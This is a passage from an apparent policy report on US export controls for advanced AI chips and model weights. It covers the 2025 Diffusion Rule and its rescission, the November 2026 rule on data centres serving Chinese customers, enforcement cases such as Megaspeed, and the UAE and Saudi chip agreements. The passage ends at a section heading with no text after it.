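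Both kinds of company had to meet strict conditions. Their data centres had to reach the security standard the US government requires for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud services, and an independent assessor had to check them every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Staff with unescorted access had to pass vetting, and companies had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government or armed forces of an arms-embargoed country. Twice a year, companies had to tell BIS what chips they had and where they were. National applicants also had to list their customers and show how they could prove that the chips had not moved, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

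An exclusivity condition required a validated end user to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or advanced networking equipment made by companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. The user also had to follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology, even if it was not an American company, and notify the US government of joint ventures with Chinese firms. Some of these requirements have a security purpose, since networking equipment could give its maker access to the user's systems. The ban on Chinese AI chips is harder to explain on security grounds, because having Huawei chips in a data center does not help anyone steal the Nvidia chips there. The ban does deprive Huawei of a customer.

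The rule's exclusivity condition applied only to companies that sought validated status, which is narrower than CSIS's description of the rule as forcing countries to choose sides. Small orders and licences under the ordinary cap carried no such condition, and one company in a country could give up Chinese equipment to gain validated status while another kept using it. Governments could therefore hedge even if their largest AI companies could not, although American officials might have asked for more when they negotiated government assurances.

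The two versions also differed in how much discretion BIS kept. BIS undertook to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, as appropriate, and to add no conditions beyond those published. It made neither commitment for national status. A national applicant might face extra requirements depending on its country, and its eligibility depended on an arrangement between its government and the United States. If either government ended that arrangement, the company could lose its status even if it had complied with every term.

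### The control on model weights

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. It created a new entry on the US control list, ECCN 4E091, for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. (An ECCN is the code that identifies an item under export control.)

The count works as follows. Each parameter requires roughly two operations when the model processes a piece of training data and four more when the training program adjusts the model. Training a model with N parameters on D pieces of data therefore takes about

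6 × N × D operations.

A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. Developers had to count later training as well as the initial run. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by another model, they generally had to count the operations used to generate that data too. Otherwise a developer could have trained one large model and used its output to make a smaller one that fell under the threshold.

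Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would normally refuse one for a company from outside the top tier. An exception let American and top-tier companies store weights in their own facilities almost anywhere if they met the security requirements. A new version of the foreign direct product rule also extended American jurisdiction to weights that a foreign company produced abroad on controlled chips.

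The rule exempted published weights. BIS reasoned that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks at the time, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there was little reason to steal it. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever a developer anywhere, including in China, published the weights of a stronger model.

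A company could adapt an open-weight model without making it subject to export controls if the additional training stayed within a limit. That limit was a fixed number of operations or 25% of the operations used in the original training, whichever was higher. The fixed number is 2 × 10^25 in the rule's preamble but 2.5 × 10^25 in the control list entry.

Validated end users could not train controlled models outside the United States and the 18 favoured countries. They could still run such models in other countries, and the rule added no restrictions on using a model over the internet. American policy in January 2025 thus treated internet access as the safe way to share a powerful model with the rest of the world, though the order of June 2026 would later restrict it.

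### What Malaysia could have obtained

These routes mattered to countries with large plans, such as Malaysia. According to CSIS, its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that built for advanced Nvidia chips. Nvidia and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL had a $4.3 billion partnership. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts.

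| Route | Limit, in H100-equivalents | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 a year for each buyer | Certificate from the buyer; notice to BIS |
| Ordinary licences | About 50,000 for the whole country, 2025–2027 | Firm purchase order; BIS review |
| Licences with government assurances | Up to about 100,000 for the whole country | Malaysia commits to protect the chips |
| National validated end user | About 320,000 for each company in 2027 | No reliance on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking; security checks; customer list; arrangement between governments |
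| Universal validated end user | Up to 7% of the owner's world total | The American or top-tier owner meets the security and China conditions |

If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, then 50,000 of them need 70 megawatts, about 4% of the capacity Malaysia planned for advanced Nvidia chips. Newer chips do more work for each unit of power, so the same cap would have filled even less of that capacity. Without further commitments, most of the new buildings would have had no chips.

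Government assurances would have doubled the allowance but still left it far below the plans. If YTL and two other Malaysian companies had each obtained national status, the three could have had 960,000 H100s between them by 2027. With the doubled cap, the country's limit would have been over a million, about twenty-one times what it could have had by refusing all commitments. In practice, the supply of chips and the speed of approvals would have kept the number lower, but the difference gives an idea of how much Washington was offering in return for alignment.

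YTL would have had to keep its data centres free of Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment and give BIS a list of its customers. Its terms would not have barred a customer such as ByteDance from renting compute to run models, but ByteDance could not have imported its own chips into Malaysia because its headquarters are in China.

Malaysia could also have left the investment to American companies. An American company with two million H100-equivalents worldwide could have installed 140,000 in Malaysia under universal status, and several companies could have done so. Malaysia would have gained construction work, some jobs and nearby compute, but the American companies would have owned the chips and decided who used them. CSIS expected the approval process to push countries towards relying on American companies. A data-centre owner with loans to repay could not leave a building empty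 while waiting for national status, and might prefer to lease it to an American cloud company that already had approval.

Alignment with the United States would not have given Malaysia everything that the top tier had. A Malaysian company would still have faced a presumption of denial if it wanted the weights of a leading closed model, and a validated company could not have trained a model above 10^26 operations in Malaysia without special permission. The rule also did not set out how Malaysia could join the 18 countries in the top tier.

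### The argument over the rule

The argument that the rule could bind other states rests on how much more compute validated status allowed than the ordinary cap. A company that gave up Chinese equipment could have six times as much compute by 2027 as its whole country could otherwise license. CSIS calls this the rule's theory of success. Countries would turn to American cloud companies, or to local companies on American terms, and would then find it expensive to move data, retrain staff and rewrite software for another supplier such as Huawei.

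The offer was weak as a long-term promise because BIS set no limits beyond 2027 and planned to review later allocations every year. A Malaysian company might spend heavily to remove Chinese equipment by 2026 without knowing how many chips it could have in 2028. Hirschman's argument implies that the caps would also have limited American leverage, since countries that did not seek validated status would have had few American chips to lose.

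Supporters could also defend the rule on security grounds, whether or not it bound other states to the United States. Its reporting requirements would have given BIS regular information it lacked about where large numbers of chips were. Limits on the number of chips in middle-tier countries would have left fewer spare chips for smugglers. BIS also argued that keeping the largest clusters and the weights of the most capable models in fewer places would give governments time to understand the dangers of each generation of models before it spread. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so this concern is hard to dismiss even for people who think the country list was badly drawn.

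The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its three-year schedule would improve predictability, and the Gulf states had some reason to agree. On a web page for exporters, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS promised to publish how much of each country's allowance remained. Buyers could not see where they stood under case-by-case licensing.

On the day the rule appeared, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission objected to its treatment of EU members and said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also objected publicly. The rule's country list divided the EU's single market. A German company could install as many chips as it liked in Munich, but in Warsaw it would need either a licence under Poland's cap or universal status, with its 7% limit. A Polish company could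 not use the top-tier exception even for a data centre in Germany.

A defender of the rule could reply that export enforcement is mostly a national responsibility, so its quality can differ between EU members, and that large American and German companies could still build in Poland. Their projects would have met much of the need for compute, but the political complaint would have remained, because Poland is among America's most committed allies and the rule included no explanation of what Poland had done wrong or how it could fix it.

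Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule misguided and said that it would control technology already found in gaming computers. The rule's exception for chips not designed for data centres largely answers that objection. Lost sales of data-centre chips were a more serious worry for Nvidia, though some of that demand would have moved to other countries. CSIS expected Australia to gain the most from projects displaced from countries such as Malaysia, and thought that Britain, Japan and several other favoured countries would benefit too. The damage to Nvidia therefore depended on how quickly those countries could supply power and buildings, while investors in Malaysia would have lost out regardless.

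CSIS disputes the view of some defenders that few countries would notice the caps because most had no plans for 50,000 advanced chips. It accepts that only a handful of countries do leading AI research, but argues that forbidding a country to try to reach the frontier is more likely to cause resentment than telling it that it is unlikely to succeed. Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Brazil and the Gulf states also had projects large enough for the limits to matter immediately. In India, for example, Reliance Industries had announced a 3-gigawatt campus.

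CSIS predicted a gradual change in which middle-tier states would accept the American terms in public while pooling money for their own chips and relying more on open-weight models. As a backup, those chips would only need to be good enough to keep important services running, even if they did not match Nvidia's. CSIS did not expect these states to go over to China, whose companies could not supply enough chips in early 2025. SemiAnalysis projected that total production of Huawei's recent Ascend chips would reach 1.8 million by the end of the year, compared with 14.3 million more-powerful AI chips in use by American companies in the United States.

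The exemption for published weights might have encouraged this, because a middle-tier company that trained a very large model on American chips could escape the control on its weights by publishing them. But CSIS noted that few such companies had enough compute to train a model of that size, and that a cloud provider could not be sure in advance that a customer would publish the result. It thought the caps were more likely to lead developers to build smaller, more efficient open models, many of them based on Chinese ones.

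These were forecasts, and the rule did not last long enough to test them. CSIS proposed keeping the system but softening it with an intermediate tier for countries that had large projects and agreed to stronger enforcement. This would have given Malaysia or India a visible reward for cooperating, though not full top-tier status. It would also have required Washington to say openly what each country lacked.

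### The decision not to enforce it

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement at some later time.

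Much like the rule's critics, BIS said that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". BIS did not dispute in the announcement that chips were leaking to China, and it issued further guidance on diversion the same day. The new administration rejected the public ranking of countries with fixed quotas. The same week, it announced AI partnerships in the Gulf, where it could set terms for one government at a time.

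CSIS had thought it more likely than not that the new administration would keep the rule and expand it, partly because it would be useful in negotiations. The administration did want bargaining power, but a published quota has drawbacks for a government that prefers to make deals, because buyers know what they can get without offering anything in return and other countries can judge any concession against the quota.

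The rule's text remained in the federal regulations for more than a year. Its Federal Register entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists 67 public comments and a planned follow-up titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". In August 2026, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still showed the exception for the 18 favoured countries.

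The episode gave states mixed evidence about how far to trust American terms. The policy change lifted a limit that many governments resented, and no country lost chips because of it. But the three-year schedule had lasted only four months, so a company that began replacing its Chinese equipment in January, expecting national status in return, would have found by mid-May that the programme had no clear future.

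## Licensing after the tiers: discretion, the November 2026 rule and enforcement

### Eighteen months of case-by-case licensing

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters fell back on the older list of countries that needed licences. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) begins that list with Afghanistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Bahrain. Poland and Malaysia could buy freely again, but a company in Bahrain had to apply for a licence. With the country allowances gone, it could not know beforehand how many chips it might get or what officials would want in return. The large Gulf licences came out of bargaining under these conditions.

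The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, so sellers could rely only on BIS's statement that it would not enforce the requirement. Morrison Foerster points out that companies also could not tell whether the parts of the Diffusion Rule that restated earlier guidance still applied. A government can withdraw a promise not to enforce a rule more easily than it can reinstate a rule it has repealed, so a cautious buyer had reason to consider the old caps when assessing its risk of being cut off.

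The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did publish terms for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review in January, and the law firm Pillsbury describes the conditions. A US laboratory free of Chinese control must test a sample from each batch. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Officials also review the buyer's physical security and how it screens remote users. These conditions limit supply and reduce leaks, but they do little to tie the buyer to the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* adds that the H200 policy creates ambiguity and is hard to enforce.

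Enforcement of the existing rules was uneven too. On 31 May 2026, BIS had to issue guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China also applied to their subsidiaries abroad, such as a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy AI chips* (2026) reports a claim that such subsidiaries had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and suggests that these purchases could help explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia in 2025. If the claim is right, the requirement had little effect in its first two and a half years.

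### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce used its powers under a 2018 law to act without first inviting comments. Companies and governments may comment until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's statement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which BIS must administer.

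The rule removed most of what remained of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. It kept an exception for chips that companies receive to develop, make or store them, and it kept American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips wherever they go. A chip on its way to Poland, for example, is still subject to American export law, but the seller no longer needs a licence to send it there.

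The rule restored the pre-2025 licence requirements for the older country groups. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted. The Secretary of Commerce can add any other country after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Sellers do not need the new licence to supply chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. They only have to report the transactions. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, without waiting for approval, but sales to a Malaysian company building there require a licence.

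The new rule also affects states that hope to design their own chips. When a manufacturer such as TSMC makes an advanced logic chip for a designer that BIS has not approved, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise. The new rule leaves fewer ways to show this if the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. A start-up in Singapore or Brazil will therefore find it harder to get a chip made, even one that has nothing to do with AI. This weakens the outside option for such states, because a local chip is one of the few alternatives to Nvidia that would not come from China, and most designers would need TSMC or Samsung to produce it.

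### Data centres with Chinese customers

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips abroad that they could not buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by a Washington law firm, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate that rented capacity abroad makes up 23% of China's computing power in 2026, and finds that two-thirds of the overseas rental demand is for capacity in Southeast Asia. Together, these figures imply that about 15% of China's computing power is in the region.

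The new rule controls the rental of computing power by restricting the supply of chips to data centres. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. (In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable.) Officials decide applications case by case. The rule covers data centres anywhere abroad, including those with American owners, so it could apply to ByteDance's capacity in Finland as well as in Malaysia.

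The limit equals about 760 H100s or, by the conversion CSIS used for the 2025 caps, about 200 of Nvidia's GB300s, which would fill fewer than three racks of 72. It is less than half what one buyer could have imported each year under the small-order exception of 2025. Garcia Herrero says it covers almost any AI data centre. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. A limit this low prevents Chinese developers from combining many medium-sized rentals into a large cluster, but it also applies to customers who only want to run an existing model for their users.

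Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 for local customers, and a Chinese developer offers to rent 1,000 of them in 2027. The 1,000 chips amount to 15.8 million TPP. No chip would move, but the Malaysian company would be changing their use, so it must get a licence first. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. It could rent out 700 (about 11.1 million TPP) without a licence under this control. It would need a licence to rent out 700 at each of two sites that share work and data as a single system, because the rule adds linked data centres together.

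Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products an app shows, are exempt from the licence requirement. The exemption comes with reporting and due-diligence conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). These conditions matter because the same chips could also be used to train a model, which only someone monitoring the workload would detect.

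BIS's authority over chips already abroad is less secure than its authority over new shipments. Wiley thinks the rule narrows the 2009 position without overturning it. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers contestable. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle the matter for the future. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says the bill would clarify BIS's statutory power over compute rented remotely, and recommends a wider definition of cloud infrastructure than the Senate text contains. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the House has passed the bill, but that industry groups and foreign governments are resisting such a broad new power.

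The treatment of existing data centres reflects this difference. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 "or face future export restrictions", in the words of BIS. Even if a court decided that BIS could not regulate what an operator does with chips it already owns, BIS could still refuse to let it have more.

### Tiers by ownership

Like the Diffusion Rule, the new system sorts countries, but it restricts fewer of them and gives more weight to who owns the data centre. For orders above the old small-order limit, the two rules compare as follows.

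| Buyer | Chips in | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company | Poland | Licence under a country cap | No licence for the destination |
| Malaysian company | Malaysia | Licence under a country cap, or national status | Licence |
| American company | Malaysia | Universal status, with up to 7% of its total there | No licence; the seller reports |
| Bahraini company | Bahrain | Licence under a country cap, or national status | Licence |

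Most of the old middle tier has benefited from the change, and Poland's complaint no longer applies. It is harder to say whether the five new countries are better off. Malaysia no longer faces a fixed ceiling, but it has also lost the published terms that came with it, including the larger allowance for companies that gave up Chinese AI chips. Licensing officials can still privately ask applicants to give up those chips, and applicants have no published schedule to check the demand against.

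The rule also directly threatens governments that tolerate evasion. Commerce may consider import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status for the country in the export control system, and blacklisting the companies involved. Import restrictions could affect exports unrelated to AI, such as furniture or rubber gloves. In the notation of the earlier section, the threat of these measures raises q, the chance of losing access if a state breaks the terms, and increases what the state would lose.

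It probably also raises p, the chance that a buyer loses access despite complying. In three days, Malaysian companies went from buying freely to needing a licence, even if they had no Chinese customers. EconoTimes reports that President Trump told a White House briefing on 20 November that the United States was not allowing data centres to go into other countries. He promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them and said he had not yet briefed his own officials. The rule that had taken effect the day before allows such data centres, but requires licences for some owners and reports for others. Congress may change the terms again. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes a push to add further export controls to the annual defence bill.

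The exclusion for American companies affects local companies most. Garcia Herrero finds that companies built only 16% of Southeast Asia's data centres for their own use. The other 84% are shared facilities owned by American private equity firms, regional conglomerates and China-linked platforms, and bank loans finance most of them. Two of these platforms, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the ten largest operators. Both are at a disadvantage because their main tenants need licences and neither platform can use the exclusion itself.

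A Malaysian conglomerate without Chinese tenants loses less, but it still loses from delay. World compute grows 3.3-fold a year, or by about half every four months. If a company waits four months for a licence, its chips therefore make up a third less of the world total than they would have on the day it applied. It also pays interest on an empty building while it waits. It could avoid both losses by renting the building to an American cloud company, which brings its own chips and needs no licence.

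If many local owners do this, Malaysia may end up with as much compute on its soil as before, but the compute would be rented, and Washington can withdraw it faster. So the exclusion can increase American leverage over Malaysia without any condition that mentions alignment. It also gives Malaysia a motive to find chips its own companies can control.

American companies may be easier to supervise, since American courts can reach their assets and executives, but this does not explain why the exclusion does not cover British and Japanese companies. The 2025 rule would have let them apply for universal status, but in Malaysia they now need the same licence as a local firm. Either BIS doubts their governments would police them, or commercial advantage played some part in the drafting.

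### What Washington can check after delivery

Most checks happen before a chip ships. The seller identifies the buyer, asks about its owners and the intended use, and applies for a licence if one is needed. After delivery, BIS relies on reports, company records and end-use checks, in which officials visit a site to see whether the chips are there. Chip controls depend on someone being able to confirm who is using a chip after its sale and notice if it moves to a third country. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the controls themselves provide neither ability.

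The investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, illustrates how long it can take to act. Johnson relays reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. EconoTimes gives the chronology from statements by the Justice and Commerce departments:

- 2024: Commerce opens an investigation after identifying possible diversion of chips.
- May 2025: Commerce asks Nvidia for records.
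- June 2025: Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed. BIS agents inspect a site in Singapore together with local police, and the Justice Department then takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
- November 2026: House Democrats ask Commerce whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry.

Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist on 24 November 2026. That was about 17 months after the inspection. Investigators may have had good reasons to move slowly, since a blacklisting warns suspects. But at recent growth rates, world compute would have multiplied more than fivefold in that time, and chips that reached China in 2025 would have done much of their useful work by the time of the blacklisting.

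One of the blacklisted companies is Speedmatrix, in Malaysia. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to YTL, Nvidia's Malaysian partner. If so, an inspector counting the chips would have found them in the right building. But the problem would have been who was using them, and the inspector could not reliably have learned that from a visit.

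Proposals to verify a chip's location have the same limit. The usual method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signed reply within 3 milliseconds means a round trip of at most 600 kilometres and a chip no more than 300 kilometres from the server. A chip in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Johor, would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer a server there. The test could expose a smuggled chip cheaply, as long as nobody can extract its signing key, but it would have detected nothing wrong in the arrangement the New York Times described.

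Checking use is harder. Cloud companies keep billing records of who rents how many chips and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as ready to use for monitoring now. Software can also recognise AI training from power and network activity, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, though nobody has shown that it works when a customer disguises the workload. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Each operator would be under the limit and would see only its own share. Someone would have to compare the records of all ten, across several countries, to find that one customer was using 7,000 chips.

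Meters built into the chips could one day close that gap. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but its counters are meant for debugging, and an owner can get at them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started in 2026, they would be widespread in 2031 at the earliest. Going by Epoch AI's figures, most of the chips now on sale will no longer be used for frontier training by then.

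For now, BIS relies on exporters and data-centre owners to investigate their own customers, and on local police to gain entry to sites. The November rule increases the workload with licence applications from five more countries, reports on American-owned sites, reviews of Chinese tenants and checks on recommender systems. It also shifts risk to operators. Previously BIS had to discover that a data centre was misusing its chips, but an operator with a large Chinese tenant must now come forward by February or knowingly be in breach.

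### What it can take back

Besides stopping new supplies, BIS can fine a company that does business in the United States and blacklist it so that suppliers stay away. Stronger measures need the help of the state where the chips are. After the Megaspeed blacklisting, Malaysia's investment authority was ordered to tell data-centre operators not to host or serve the seven entities. If operators comply, the Malaysian entities will lose the data centres where their chips run.

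For a state that loses its supply, the damage depends on time. Let g be the yearly growth factor of world compute and d the share of the state's chips that fail each year. After t years, its share of world compute, compared with its share on the day of the cut-off, is

(1 − d)^t ÷ g^t.

The table assumes that the state started with 50,000 H100s and 5% of the chips fail each year. It also includes a slower growth rate, because a 3.3-fold yearly increase may not last.

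| Time since cut-off | Chips still working | Share left if world compute grows 3.3-fold a year | Share left if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 48,700 | 54% | 69% |
| 1 year | 47,500 | 29% | 48% |
| 2 years | 45,100 | 8% | 23% |
| 3 years | 42,900 | 2% | 11% |

A state that wants to train leading models would soon fall behind if its chip supply stopped. Ansari notes that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If the state's chips could finish a frontier training run in 90 days when the supply stopped, they would need almost a year to finish a new frontier run one year later. Two years after the supply stopped, a new frontier run would take them nearly four years, even if none had failed.

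A state that wants AI for its hospitals and tax offices would hardly notice a cut-off at first. It would still have 95% of its chips after a year, and those chips might do more useful work because developers keep finding ways to use hardware more efficiently. The threat of a cut-off is therefore strongest against the few states with frontier ambitions and against companies whose plans depend on growth. Investors in Malaysia reacted before anyone had lost a chip. Shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects with many Chinese customers, or without a clear way to comply, could have trouble raising money.

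An individual operator can make the same calculation. Suppose a Chinese tenant will bring in a profit of 50 a year for three more years, or 150 in total, and no other tenant is available. If the operator plans an expansion worth 300, it will give up the tenant to keep its supply of new chips. But if its building is already full and its next expansion is worth only 100, it will keep the tenant unless it fears fines or blacklisting. The threat to future supply is therefore least effective against operators that have just received all the chips they ordered.

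The leader could keep more leverage by delivering in stages. A buyer that has received 20,000 of the 100,000 chips it ordered could still lose the other 80,000. But it also has a building and loans sized for all 100,000, and its supplier can change the terms four more times. A buyer that distrusts Washington will want a second supplier before it signs, or a discount for the risk.

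## Chips for conditions: the Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the fullest example of states bargaining for access to American AI. Both have cheap energy and large state funds to spend on data centres, and both needed an American licence for advanced chips even before the Diffusion Rule. When BIS dropped that rule, they had no published quota to rely on, so they negotiated. Each government works mainly through one company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42 in Abu Dhabi. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund backs Humain in Riyadh. Imposing a condition on either company is therefore nearly the same as imposing it on the state.

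### G42's break with Huawei

Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that Chinese technology filled G42's data centres until about 2024. G42 then removed its Huawei equipment and moved work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft technology, and said the deal was backed by a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments.

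The deal paired an exclusivity condition with a replacement supplier, which made the condition easier to accept. It also increased American leverage, because Microsoft can withhold a cloud service quickly, whereas a Huawei server keeps working until it wears out. As auditor, Microsoft had strong reason to prevent a scandal but less reason to report small breaches to Washington, because a freeze on G42's licences would have hurt its own investment.

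### The agreements of May 2025

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the U.S. and UAE governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt first phase, with G42 leading a consortium of American partners. That phase became Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank (G42, 2025).

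According to Egan, the United States agreed to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had sought 100,000 a year for itself, a fifth of the total. Most of the rest would presumably go to American companies with data centres in the country. Just Security also estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, 500,000 chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts, and the full campus could power three and a half years of imports.

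The Saudi agreements, by contrast, were several deals between companies, in which Egan counts over $80 billion of investment in both directions. Nvidia was to begin by sending Humain 18,000 GB300s, its most advanced chips at the time. Humain spoke in a press release of 600,000 chips over three years.

In both countries, the deals were announced before their terms were settled. Egan noted in July 2025 that the parties were still working out the details, including security. Announcing early weakened both sides in the talks that followed, because Washington had already advertised the sales as a success and the Gulf governments had begun planning buildings for chips that had not been licensed.

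### Conditions on money, security and ownership

Investment in the United States was the most publicised condition. The Emirates pledged $1.4 trillion, and Just Security cites reports that the Commerce Department approved chip sales only after pressing the country to honour its pledges. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), issued when the licences came through, also linked the sales to investment, listing Emirati investments in American data centres, energy systems and chip plants. Some of this money buys compute in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reports that Core42, a G42 company, took 20 megawatts in a converted office building in Minneapolis, a very small amount compared with a 5-gigawatt campus.

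The security conditions are less clear. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, from November 2025, made the licences for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It did not list these requirements, and said that BIS was still discussing them with the companies. It also contained no limit on Chinese equipment or staff, whereas the Diffusion Rule had specified which suppliers and former government employees an approved company had to avoid. Washington may well have imposed similar terms in private, but other states cannot see them and so cannot learn what a licence requires.

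By March 2026 G42, trying to satisfy American officials, was running what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. It had also proposed adding a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would show American officials who was using its clusters. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes cryptographic tracking of every workload and continuous checks that only authorised customers have access. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February that G42 had voluntarily agreed to build the system and that it might become a model for others (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, 2026). Six weeks later the State Department said more cautiously that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the idea (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).

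Such a system would reveal more than an inspector's count of the chips. Cryptographic records are hard to alter, so G42 could not easily hide a workload once the system had logged it. But the records would identify only the customer who signed the contract. If a Chinese developer rented chips through a company registered in Dubai, someone would still have to investigate who owned that company.

The first large licences also depended on who would own the chips. In autumn 2025 the United States approved exports of Nvidia chips worth tens of billions of dollars to the Emirates, but only for American companies with data centres there. G42 received none, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, which cites Bloomberg. In Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), the company responded that it had the procedures to house such chips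 safely and to own them.

### From licence to delivery

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Each allowance equals about 135,000 H100s by the conversion CSIS used for the Diffusion Rule, or 2.7 times what the rule would normally have licensed for either country over three years. It was still only about a third of what G42 had wanted each year, and 6% of the total in Humain's press release. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approval as a precedent and a core part of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy".

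Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. The Emirates waited until May 2026, when the ambassador announced that a first batch had arrived but didn't say how many chips it contained, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). By then, a year had passed since the agreement. At recent growth rates, world compute more than triples in a year, so each chip added less than a third as much to the country's share as it would have when the agreement was made.

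Just Security attributes the delay to disputes within the American government. The Commerce Department wanted to see the investments, the State Department remained uneasy about sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about Emirati relations with China. Officials who share those worries would call the delay prudent. The reason matters little to a buyer estimating its cut-off risk, because an agreement between two presidents had not been enough to get the chips delivered.

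### The war with Iran

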